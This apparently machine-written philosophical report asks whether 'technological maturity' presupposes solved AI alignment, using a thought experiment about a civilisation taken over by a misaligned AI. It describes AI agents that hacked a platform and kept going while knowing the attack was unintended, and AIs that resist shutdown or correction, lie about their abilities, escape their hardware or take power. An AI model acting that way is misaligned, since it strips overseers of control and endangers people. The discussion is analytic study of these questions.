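# Does "technological maturity" already include solved AI alignment?

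## The question and the terms it uses

Technological maturity is a term from the study of humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a civilisation whose economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Such a civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build artificial minds far more capable than ours. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also suggested that a civilisation which reaches maturity in good order may have little left to fear from permanent catastrophe. If that extends to artificial intelligence (AI), even superhuman AI would pose little threat to such a civilisation. Whether it does depends partly on what the term includes. The claim may be true by definition if a civilisation only counts as mature once it has learned to make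 AI behave as intended, but it needs a separate argument if maturity means physical capability alone.

Suppose two civilisations, Alder and Birch, have exactly the same technology, including probes, medicine and computers, and can do nearly everything physics allows. A single AI runs each one. Alder's AI does what its makers built it to do. Birch's AI pursues a goal its makers never intended, such as calculating ever more decimals of pi, and they cannot stop it. Two people could agree on every fact about Alder and Birch and still disagree about whether both are technologically mature.

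Birch is less contrived than it may look. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a superintelligent AI without serious rivals would have reason to perfect its technology almost whatever its final goal, because better manufacturing and space travel help with nearly any project. An AI devoted to computing pi could use more computers, and building them takes much the same engineering that a benevolent AI would need. Bostrom does list exceptions. For example, a ruling AI might avoid a technology that could threaten its own stability. The two inventories might therefore not match item for item, but the case doesn't require them to.

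### Superintelligence, goals and alignment

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has conscious experience. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

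Bostrom's later work warns against assuming that a mind of this kind would also choose its ends well, as the phrase "general wisdom" might suggest. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals might be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as for curing disease.

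He allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral facts. Even if a fully rational agent would grasp such facts and act on them, a machine could plan very well without the faculty needed to grasp them. The consequence for anyone building an AI, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes, is that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

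Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. Such a model learns from text by people who mostly condemn murder and theft, so it picks up their values along with their knowledge. If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, he argues, it will never propose human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that an agent with a single fixed goal would have to check every conceivable step against that goal, a task no physical computer could finish.

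Heylighen is surely right that language models absorb a great deal of human morality, but the way engineers train one family of systems cannot refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which minds are possible. The objection could make Birch improbable if every future superintelligence descended from language models and acted on the values it had absorbed. There is already some evidence against the second condition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses a recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on, and one of them noted that its peers were doing the same. We can infer little about the agents' final goals, if they have any, from a single incident, but it shows that a model can register what people want without acting on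 it. Birch also doesn't depend on the AI being single-minded, since one with a jumble of humanlike values in the wrong proportions would serve just as well, so long as its makers had not meant it to have them.

The evaluators at METR, who investigated the break-in, classed it as a case of misalignment. Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct what they are meant to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions and values may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, and whether an AI counts as aligned can depend on which group's we use. Alder's AI is aligned with its makers. It would still be aligned with them if they were a small clique who meant to enslave everyone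 else, but it would be badly misaligned with most people in Alder.

Großmann also distinguishes two meanings of "misaligned". It can mean that a system departs from a specified target, such as what its developer intended, or that its behaviour led to harm. A system that meets its target can still cause harm by accident, and one that departs from it may cause none. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2000. It behaved as it should have, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers cause severe harm decades later, that AI would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences, and there is no obvious date after which harms should stop counting. Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance.

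That usage seems better here too. By that standard, Birch's AI is misaligned because its makers did not intend it to pursue pi, and it would still be misaligned if it confined its computers to a single unused moon and harmed nobody. If "aligned" only meant "turned out harmless", aligned AI would be safe by definition, and there would be no point in asking whether mature civilisations have aligned AI.

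### Existential risk and its four classes

An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of what it could have become. Bostrom stresses permanence, and illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and a long history would still lie ahead. He believed most people would see the first war's difference from peace as the greater one. Bostrom roughly estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout, there is room for at least ten million billion more human lives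 of normal length on Earth alone.

He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes and defines each in terms of technological maturity. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. A large enough asteroid strike would cause this, though he thinks one is very unlikely in any given century. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime with ubiquitous surveillance blocks further technical change.

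Flawed realization covers cases where humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that secures only a small part of the value it might have had and that nobody can feasibly correct afterwards. One of Bostrom's examples is a civilisation in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological minds. Such a civilisation might be enormously rich, but arguably nobody would exist to benefit from the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them permanently, for instance in an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials. The eventual heat death of the universe does not count as ruination, provided humanity has made reasonably good use of its potential by then.

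Two details of this scheme bear on Alder and Birch. First, "humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, not our biological species. If Birch's AI killed every human being and carried on with its calculations, humanity would not be extinct, and the catastrophe would have to fall under one of the other headings. Second, Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas calling a realization flawed, or a later development ruinous, requires a judgement about what is worth having.

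Bostrom's optimism about maturity appears in his discussion of subsequent ruination. He writes that its probability "might be low", and perhaps extremely low if the initial setup is right, for reasons that include scattered space colonies and superintelligent foresight. This report examines a simpler and bolder claim, called the safety-at-maturity claim here, that once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, superintelligent AI poses little existential risk to it. This claim covers only risk from AI, whereas Bostrom was considering ruin from any source. It also omits his condition that the civilisation reached maturity without a dismal and irremediable flaw.

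Bostrom continues to state this kind of condition explicitly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says that "aligned superintelligence" could reduce other global threats, for example by helping to avert wars and counter new bioweapons, and he lists catastrophic misalignment separately among the dangers of building superintelligence. Anyone who omits the word "aligned" must believe either that it makes no difference or that "mature" already covers it.

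### Three readings of "technological maturity"

On the narrow reading, maturity covers only production and control of the physical world, not alignment. Alder and Birch are equally mature because they have the same probes and computers, and they differ only in what the AI in charge does with them. The safety-at-maturity claim is then a substantive prediction. One imaginable bad case like Birch does not refute the claim that the risk is small, but a defender would need to give some reason to think such cases are rare.

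It also matters when Birch went wrong. If its makers still controlled the AI when they reached maturity and lost control later, Birch is a case of subsequent ruination, which is unlikely according to the claim. If the AI seized control before maturity and completed the technology itself, Birch is a flawed realization. A defender could then reply that little risk remains after maturity because there is little left to lose. That reply would keep the claim true as worded, but it would provide little of the reassurance that people want from it.

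On the broad reading, a mature civilisation also knows how to build AI with reliably chosen aims. This reading is appealing because an AI is a physical artefact, and a civilisation that cannot control what its own machines pursue seems to fall short of the greatest possible control over nature. But it is less obvious which of the two civilisations is mature on this reading. If know-how counts as technology, and Alder and Birch have identical technology, then either both have the method or neither does. Birch's AI may know how to build successors with whatever aims it chooses, and use the method to build more AIs devoted to pi, in which case Birch is mature. Or Alder's makers may have had no reliable method and been lucky with the one AI they built, in which case Alder is not mature. The broad reading also doesn't make the safety-at-maturity claim true by definition, because someone who knows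 how to choose an AI's aims can choose terrible ones.

On the outcome reading, maturity requires not only knowledge but also that the AIs holding power are in fact aligned with good aims. Birch fails this test whatever its AI knows. Alder passes only if its makers' intentions were good, so it would fail if its makers were the clique of would-be slave-owners, even though their AI serves them faithfully. People may adopt this reading because they so often encounter the idea of maturity alongside hopeful assumptions. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), for example, describes life at technological maturity after supposing that we develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. If the term includes those suppositions, the safety-at-maturity claim comes close to being true by definition, at least for as long as the good aims last. But then nobody could tell whether a civilisation was mature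 by inspecting its technology alone. They would also have to find out what its AIs were aiming at and whether those aims were good.

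## How Bostrom and others define technological maturity

Bostrom wrote about mature civilisations some years before he formally defined maturity. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a "posthuman" stage of civilisation, at which humankind has acquired most of the technological capabilities that we can already show to be consistent with physical laws and with limits on materials and energy. He also calls this a "mature stage of technological development". An abstract of his later restatement, *Are you in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2016), replaces "posthuman" with "technological maturity", so the two terms seem to mean much the same thing.

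### The posthuman stage

Bostrom needed the idea to estimate how much computing power our descendants might have. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second, and another author had estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, which the planet-sized computer could perform in about a millionth of a second or less. A civilisation with such machines could run a vast number of "ancestor-simulations", and if enough civilisations did so, most people with experiences like ours would be living in one.

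The argument needs only a little arithmetic. Let P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that go on to reach the posthuman stage. Let I be the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and let N be the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then P × I × N simulated ones, each with about as many people in it, so the share of people who live in simulations is

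(P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches the stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, the product is 100 and the share is 100/101, about 99 per cent. Bostrom thinks N would be extremely large, so he concludes that either P is close to zero, I is close to zero, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

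This argument uses separate quantities for reaching the posthuman stage and for wanting to run simulations. Bostrom suggests that nearly all posthuman civilisations might decline to run them because they all come to think it wrong, given the suffering of the simulated people, or because they reliably enforce laws against it. He is sceptical of the ethical explanation, since we usually think it good that the human race exists. But he treats both the ethics and the laws of a posthuman civilisation as open questions. A cruel civilisation with planet-sized computers would still be posthuman, so the outcome reading doesn't fit.

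It is less clear whether a posthuman civilisation must know how to choose an AI's aims. Bostrom requires only "most" of the relevant capabilities, so a civilisation could lack any particular one. He also counts only those we can already show to be possible. Drexler had a design for his sugar-cube computer, but nobody in 2003 had anything comparable for a superintelligence with reliably chosen aims.

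Bostrom does suggest that a posthuman simulator could follow the beliefs of every simulated person and edit the brain of anyone who noticed something wrong with the simulation. But those people would be far simpler than the simulator, and editing their beliefs is presumably much easier than choosing the aims of an AI far cleverer than oneself. On balance, the 2003 paper fits the narrow reading best.

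### Technology in the wide sense

Most of the technology in the simulation argument is hardware. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009, first circulated in 2007) uses the word much more broadly, to mean all information that is useful as a means to something and that people can pass on through culture. This covers techniques, processes and institutions as well as gadgets and machines. His examples include language, tractors, machine guns, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual for running meetings.

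A reliable method for giving an AI its intended aims would be technology of this kind, because engineers could write it down and teach it to one another, and it would help with nearly any project that used AI. A lucky success, as Alder's might have been, would not qualify, because it leaves no technique to pass on.

People can also know a technique without using it well. Double-entry bookkeeping makes errors easier to catch by recording every transaction in two accounts, but a firm whose staff all know the method can still employ an embezzler. Information that is useful as a means does not settle which ends to pursue, so even the widest sense of "technology" does not imply the outcome reading.

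Bostrom prefers the neutral phrase "technological development" to "progress" because greater capability does not by definition make things go better. In the same paper, he introduces the technological completion conjecture, which says roughly that continued research will eventually yield every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all.

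Bostrom uses the wide sense of "technology" to explain how our lives came to differ from those of hunter-gatherers. He isn't defining maturity at that point, and his later definition doesn't use the word "technology". The broad reading would seem to follow if that definition required nearly all possible technology, in a sense that included methods of alignment.

### The definition phrase by phrase

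In his paper on existential risk, written in 2012 and published in 2013, Bostrom defines technological maturity as the attainment of "capabilities" that bring a civilisation's "economic productivity" and "control over nature" near the highest feasible level. Each part of the definition affects how much alignment the term might include.

Because the definition refers to "capabilities", a civilisation can be mature without using its powers for anything worthwhile, or using them much at all. Bostrom imagines a small human population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and never uses its great technological capabilities. He classes this as a flawed realization if the situation is never put right. A flawed realization by definition involves reaching technological maturity, so this population is technologically mature. In another footnote, he describes a species that dies out only after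 achieving its "capability potential", which he distinguishes from the potential for value that he hopes humanity will one day realise.

Bostrom uses "economic productivity" to mean how well a civilisation can produce things, not how much it has to produce them with. A newly mature civilisation would own little, perhaps one planet and some nearby parts of its solar system, and would need billions of years to gather even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually reach. It is mature because it could get nearly as much as possible out of each unit of matter and energy.

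It is still unclear what the output has to be. If Birch's makers want bread and their AI gives them digits of pi, they will not think their economy productive. But Bostrom says only that people *could* use mature technology to produce outcomes of great value. His example of a rich civilisation of unconscious machines suggests that productivity need not serve anyone's welfare.

The "nature" in Bostrom's phrase "control over nature" must include artificial things, even though everyday English often contrasts the two, so an AI isn't excluded for being artificial. A dam is artificial, and a civilisation whose dams kept bursting would have poor control over nature. Bostrom also counts the redesign of human biology among the mature capabilities. The nature that a mature civilisation controls therefore includes human bodies and presumably human brains, and it would be arbitrary to include brains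 but leave out computers.

Even so, some people in a mature civilisation might be unable to make some AIs do what they want. People are part of nature in this sense, but they also make up the civilisation. Bostrom describes mature civilisations that splinter into factions, which might fight wars or waste cosmic resources in a race to colonise space. He still treats these civilisations as mature, though no faction can control its rivals. Control over nature must therefore be something like the members' combined power over the physical world, rather than any one member's power over the rest. An AI could be either something the civilisation controls or one of its members.

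Finally, the level must be close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom means feasible "in the fullness of time" and without a catastrophe that prevents it. This standard is more demanding than the one in the simulation paper because it doesn't depend on what we can already show to be possible. A reliable alignment method counts as feasible if it is possible, even if nobody has thought of it yet. If no such method is possible, a civilisation can reach the maximum without one, and Birch may be as mature as a civilisation can get.

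Bostrom's definition requires a high overall level of productivity and control, not a checklist of techniques. A civilisation might lack one technique without lowering that level by much, so anyone who thinks that maturity requires alignment know-how has to show that lacking it would lower the level a great deal.

### Who has to have the capabilities

When Bostrom discusses humanity's technological maturity, he uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chose this broad meaning because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of our biological species match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe, and it might be a catastrophe to permanently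 rule out all such changes.

This seems a sensible way to allow for changes in our descendants, but it also covers Birch's AI. The AI originated on Earth, can develop science and technology, and presumably could develop language and culture if they were useful to it. Someone might object that a machine is not alive.

Bostrom largely answers that objection in footnote 14 of the paper. A mature civilisation does not have to deploy all the technologies he mentions, or even to have developed them. They only have to be available, meaning that the civilisation could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. He adds that a civilisation of superintelligent machines powerful enough to invent and implement the relevant technologies rapidly would "already count as technologically mature". He sets no condition about who built the machines or what goals they have.

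Maturity could therefore arrive much earlier than the talk of space probes and redesigned bodies suggests. Suppose Birch's AI seizes control when it has only a few data centres and some factories. It has not built any probes, but it could design one in an afternoon and quickly build the industry needed to launch it. Birch may already be mature. Likewise, if a reliable alignment method exists and the AI could easily work it out, that method is available to Birch in Bostrom's sense, even if the AI never sees a reason to develop it.

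The footnote can also support the broad reading. At an earlier time, Birch's makers still had the AI locked in a laboratory. It could have designed almost anything for them, but they did not know its goals and could not check its more complicated designs for sabotage. If the makers alone make up the civilisation, those technologies seem not to have been available to Birch, because the makers could not get a working probe just by deciding to have one. More generally, when people depend on an AI for their inventions, those inventions are available to them only if the AI cooperates.

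So a civilisation that is run by people and owes its maturity to AI probably needs its AI to be cooperative. But the broad reading requires more than this. The makers might have been lucky with their AI, as Alder's perhaps were, or they might have found a way to test the designs it produced without knowing anything about its aims. And if the AI belongs to the civilisation, as Bostrom's definition of humanity allows, the technologies may have been available to Birch all along.

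### Maturity and the "solved world"

The original description of Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* distinguishes a "solved world" from technological maturity. Its suppositions about safe development and good government come first, and it mentions maturity only afterwards, as the point at which human nature becomes "entirely malleable". Bostrom's current page for the book makes a similar supposition, that we develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and use its powers well. If maturity included all this by definition, Bostrom would not need to suppose it separately.

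Readers of the book have understood it the same way. In a 2024 review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton reads *Deep Utopia* as starting from the assumption that humans have successfully dealt with the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. An alignment method would meet at most the technological challenges. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest from the website To Summarise, Bostrom uses technological maturity to mean control over nature close to the maximum possible. Reaching utopia would also require overcoming many coordination and governance problems, which are not the subject of the book.

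The outcome reading therefore fairly describes a solved world, but not technological maturity. Birch could be fully mature without being solved.

The malleability of human nature lends some support to the broad reading. The summary also mentions "autopotency", the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states. To change their desires at will, people would need to understand in detail how the physical structure of a brain gives rise to desires. It would be strange if a civilisation understood brains that well, though evolution produced them without any plan, and had no similar understanding of the AIs it designed from scratch.

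The parallel is imperfect because someone who edits their own desires is willing, while a superintelligence with unintended aims might resist changes to them and might be clever enough to succeed. A technique that works on human brains could also fail on a mind with a very different structure. Still, "entirely malleable" goes further towards control over minds than anything in Bostrom's 2012 definition.

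### How Forethought researchers use the term

Other writers have borrowed the term and changed its meaning a little. The philosopher William MacAskill uses it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could fix the course of civilisation more or less permanently. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future. New technology has often upset established powers, and MacAskill introduces technological maturity as the point at which this would stop, because there would be no major new technology to come.

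MacAskill explains the term in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place, maturity is when society "has discovered essentially everything it could discover". In another, it is the hypothetical point at which "all major technologies have been invented". Taken literally, the first definition includes alignment methods, if there are any to find, but also all of mathematics and perhaps the truth about ethics. MacAskill can hardly need all that to explain why technological upheavals would end. The second definition fits his purpose better, and it also supports the broad reading, because a reliable way to choose an AI's aims would surely be a major technology.

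MacAskill's definition requires the major inventions to have been made already. Bostrom's footnote may not, since a superintelligence that could invent everything within a year, but has only just started, may satisfy it. A civilisation could therefore be mature on Bostrom's definition before anyone had invented a method of alignment, but not on MacAskill's, provided such a method is possible and counts as major.

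Like Bostrom, MacAskill does not treat good aims as part of maturity. He worries that a dictator could use advanced technology to hold on to power indefinitely, and maturity would help the dictator because no new invention would upset the regime. He discusses alignment separately. In one example, a dominant power aligns an AI with a constitution and gives it the means to enforce that constitution forever. He classes this as a way of gaining greater control over the future, and maturity as a way of reducing disruption. The dominant power in the example need not have reached maturity first.

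Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a related proposal to put AI guardians on space probes, raises the possibility that rogue star systems or galaxies could destroy the universe at technological maturity. That would be an odd worry if maturity guaranteed good aims. Both pieces are hard to reconcile with the outcome reading, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* is closer to the broad reading than Bostrom's definition is.

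### The case for the narrow and broad readings

Bostrom's treatment of coordination is probably the best textual evidence for the narrow reading. His wide sense of technology includes institutions, so if he had used that sense to define maturity, we would expect a mature civilisation to have about the best institutions possible. But when he describes the state we should hope to reach, he lists the ability to solve global coordination problems separately from technological capabilities and physical resources. He also lists sounder judgement and values that have not become corrupted along the way.

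Bostrom argues at one point that a mature civilisation could coordinate globally, but he doesn't derive this from maturity alone. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a mature civilisation without a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level) would decline irreversibly, which would make it irremediably flawed. A mature civilisation without such a flaw must then be able to coordinate. If maturity alone guaranteed coordination, he would not need to assume the absence of a flaw. Someone could argue in the same way that a mature civilisation without an irremediable flaw must have its AIs under control, but that conclusion would also depend on the absence of a flaw.

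Bostrom says a mature civilisation could create entirely artificial superintelligent minds and whole-brain emulations (working software copies of brains), but his examples of mature capabilities do not include choosing an AI's aims. This omission is further evidence that technological maturity does not already include solved alignment, but it is weak evidence, because he expects such a civilisation to have many other capabilities, including some we cannot yet imagine. Emulation might even partly substitute for alignment, since a faithful copy of a trustworthy person would presumably start out with that person's aims.

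A stronger argument for the broad reading is based on productivity. Bostrom expects that with mature technology most factors of production, including labour, will be interchangeable and will ultimately reduce to basic physical resources. A civilisation could then manufacture most of its workers, and many of them would presumably be AIs. If it could not predict what a new AI would try to do, it would have to devote substantial resources to supervising its AIs or leave much of their potential unused. Either way, it would get far less out of its matter and energy than a civilisation that could choose its AIs' aims. If a reliable method for choosing those aims is possible, a civilisation without one would not be close to maximum productivity.

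This is a good argument, but I suspect it works better for some civilisations than for others.

 

Birch's AI could run its factories with exact copies of itself, which would presumably share its interest in pi, and with simple machines that have no aims. It might come close to the maximum without any general method for choosing an AI's aims. The narrow reading therefore seems to fit the meaning of Bostrom's 2012 definition better, while the broad reading is a plausible prediction about many civilisations that meet the definition. Even where that prediction is right, the knowledge of how to choose an AI's aims belongs to Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole, and in Birch the AI may be the only one that has it.

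## What it would mean for alignment to be solved

Birch's AI may know how to give a new AI any aims it likes. But Birch's makers would hardly say that they had solved alignment, because only that AI knows the method and they cannot stop it. People who disagree about whether a mature civilisation has solved alignment may just mean different things by "solved".

The same ambiguity affects arguments about present-day AI. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job as an AI safety researcher because he thinks current strategies for keeping AI under human control will be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The Machine Intelligence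 Research Institute, by contrast, wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Großmann objects that this demand assumes people can solve alignment once and for all. Someone could agree with Garriga-Alonso about the systems likely to arrive soon and still think nobody has solved alignment in the institute's sense.

"Alignment" also has no settled definition. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that researchers broadly agree on the general idea, but that their definitions are diverse and often shallow, and some papers give none. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three ideals that go by the name: AI that reliably does the tasks people set it, AI that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and AI that doesn't optimise for undesirable effects in the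 world, above all by taking over. Progress on one can set back another. For example, stopping a language model from confidently stating falsehoods makes it more reliable, but would also make a model that was secretly working against its overseers more effective at doing so. The safety-at-maturity claim is mainly about takeover, so a civilisation whose AIs never made a factual error might be no safer from that risk.

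### Five conditions

"Alignment is solved" could mean that a method for reliably choosing an AI's aims exists in principle, that someone knows it, that using it takes few enough resources to be practical, that people have applied it to every AI able to take power, or that the aims it gives them are good. Each of these can be true while the next is false, as a few alternative histories of Birch show.

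Suppose a training procedure would reliably give a superintelligent AI whatever aims its makers chose, and a fifty-page manual could explain it. Nobody in Birch has written the manual, so the makers build their AI without it and get one that cares only about pi. The procedure existed all along, but it didn't help them because they didn't know it. Even a theorem that such a procedure was possible would not have helped them unless they could also learn from it what to do.

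Suppose a researcher in Birch does find the procedure, but it takes ten years to carry out and a rival company will finish its own AI in two. The extra burden of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one is called the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial explains that it can include developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, which summarises an alignment researcher's analysis, separates weaker performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before a system is ready to deploy. In Birch the delay is enough to make the method unusable, even if the finished AI would be just as capable and the expense quite modest. A world government with no rivals could have waited the ten years, so whether a method is practical depends on who else is building AI as well as on the method.

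In another history the procedure takes an afternoon. Twenty companies use it, but the director of a twenty-first thinks the worry is silly and skips it, and that company's AI takes over. Nobody would have a good reason to skip alignment if it had no downsides, but people often neglect easy precautions. Großmann also points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. If the method fails once in a million uses, and a mature civilisation runs ten million AIs that are each able to take power, it should expect about ten failures. The well-aligned AIs might stop all ten from taking power, but the civilisation would then be relying on them as well as on its method.

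Finally, every AI in Birch might have exactly the aims its makers chose, but the makers might want to own slaves. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that the usual description of alignment does not settle whose values count. People's values also change. Großmann adds that AI systems may themselves change the preferences people later use to judge them, so general approval of a civilisation's AIs would not prove that the AIs' aims had been good to begin with.

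Good results don't require a method, since Alder's makers may simply have been lucky. But then they would have no particular reason to expect the same luck with their next AI.

### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), counts the problem as solved when people have achieved four things:

- **Safety:** they avoid a "loss of control" scenario.
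- **Benefits:** they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- **Creation:** they build superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** they become able to safely elicit those agents' main beneficial capabilities.

In Carlsmith's terms, an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. Humanity loses control if this happens on a large scale and humans and better-behaved AIs fail to stop rogue AIs from becoming the dominant actors on the planet. The AIs could do this without conspiring, because many could go rogue separately and for different reasons. They might still fight or trade with one another after humans had lost all their power.

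The benefits condition requires only that some people could use the AI for good purposes if they chose, so it can be met even under a totalitarian regime that uses the AI mostly for bad ones. Elicitation means getting an AI to perform as well as it would if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

Carlsmith says that people fail on the alignment problem only if they fail on Safety, and he describes two ways of surviving without solving it. They can *avoid* the problem by never building superintelligent agents. Or they can *handle* it by building such agents and staying safe, but without becoming able to use the agents' main capabilities safely. They might trust the agents with mathematical research and nothing else. In either case, they might still get the main benefits by other means, such as narrower AIs or working copies of human brains. Carlsmith calls any outcome with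 both Safety and Benefits a "victory", and Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure".

A civilisation could in principle become mature and stay safe from AI without ever solving alignment, by not building superintelligent agents. This looks hard to keep up at maturity, though, because on Bostrom's definition a mature civilisation has nearly every important technology within easy reach, presumably including superintelligent agents. It would have to keep choosing not to build them and stop all of its members from building them too.

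Of the five conditions, Carlsmith's solution meets the requirements that a method exists and that someone knows it, provided "method" covers more than choosing aims. Carlsmith leaves the AI's motives open, so restricting what an AI is able to do can form part of the solution. The method must also be reasonably efficient. If it made an AI a thousand times slower, he says, that would be a serious drawback and could put the benefits out of reach. It must also have been competitive enough that no loss of control has happened so far.

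Safety in Carlsmith's sense is considerably narrower than freedom from existential risk. His definition does not require anyone to apply the method to every AI able to take power. By the time one group solves the problem, a rogue AI may already be loose, or less cautious groups may be too powerful to stop, and loss of control may be imminent. The definition also does not require the designers to have good aims. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it does so, the AI has not gone rogue, because its designers intended that outcome.

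He also does not require "safety at all scales", the ability to safely build even the most powerful agents possible at scientific and technological maturity. His standard can be met with an AI that barely counts as superintelligent. He hopes that once people can use such AIs safely, the AIs will help work out how to align their more powerful successors, or will report that they can't. He remarks that if they tried their hardest and failed, humans working alone would hardly have done better.

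Carlsmith's definition is a sensible target for people living now, but it doesn't require permanent safety, or even safety for the first few decades. A civilisation could therefore solve alignment in his sense decades before maturity, and then find that its method fails on the far more capable AIs that mature technology makes possible.

### Definitions that require shared values

Arbital's *Total alignment* sets a much higher standard for the AI itself. It describes an advanced agent that can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, where "value" means whatever we really do want or really should want. This agent would not need cautious instructions like "try to have a low impact", because it would already know which impacts were bad, including those of very strange plans that nobody had thought to forbid.

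An AI might design medicines on request, answer questions honestly, let people switch it off and help them keep its successors equally manageable, yet have no view on how to weigh beauty against comfort or what to do with distant galaxies. Carlsmith could count its makers as having solved alignment, but the AI would not be totally aligned by Arbital's standard, because it would miss distinctions that matter to us or ought to.

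The case for the higher standard starts from the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence, either by limiting its options or by giving it rules such as "don't lie". It would also resist correction, because an agent generally achieves its goals better if nobody changes them, and it would pursue its long-term goals as hard as it could. If those goals differed even slightly from the right ones, the argument goes, the future would contain almost nothing of value. An AI would therefore need exactly the right values from the start.

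Carlsmith doesn't take any of these steps for granted. He thinks that limits on an AI's options and rules about its conduct can probably both contribute to safety, that people should keep the ability to correct it, and that our values may not be so fragile that a small error ruins everything. That seems right for the first superintelligences, which may not be much more capable than their makers. It is less reassuring at technological maturity, when the gap could be far wider and human correction might have little effect. So how good an AI's aims have to be may depend on how powerful it is.

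In *AI alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the field as the study of how to develop advanced AIs so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. He compares this with civil engineering, which has no separate theory of "bridge safety" for making bridges that don't fall down. On his view, pointing an AI in the right direction is part of building it. The comparison supports the broad reading of maturity, since we would not call a civilisation's bridge-building nearly perfect if its bridges kept collapsing. But Birch's AI is unlike a collapsed bridge, because it plans, invents and builds superbly in pursuit of the wrong goal.

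### What each reading of maturity guarantees

The table below shows which of the five conditions follow from the definition of technological maturity. "No" means that the definition leaves open whether the condition holds. The last row gives the result for the safety-at-maturity claim.

| Does it follow by definition that… | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a method exists? | No | Yes | Yes |
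| someone knows it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| it is cheap enough to use? | No | No | No |
| it is applied to every AI able to take power? | No | No | No, but AIs already in power are aligned |
| the aims it instils are good? | No | No | Yes, for AIs in power |
| superintelligent AI poses little existential risk? | No | No | Yes, while those AIs keep their power and their aims |

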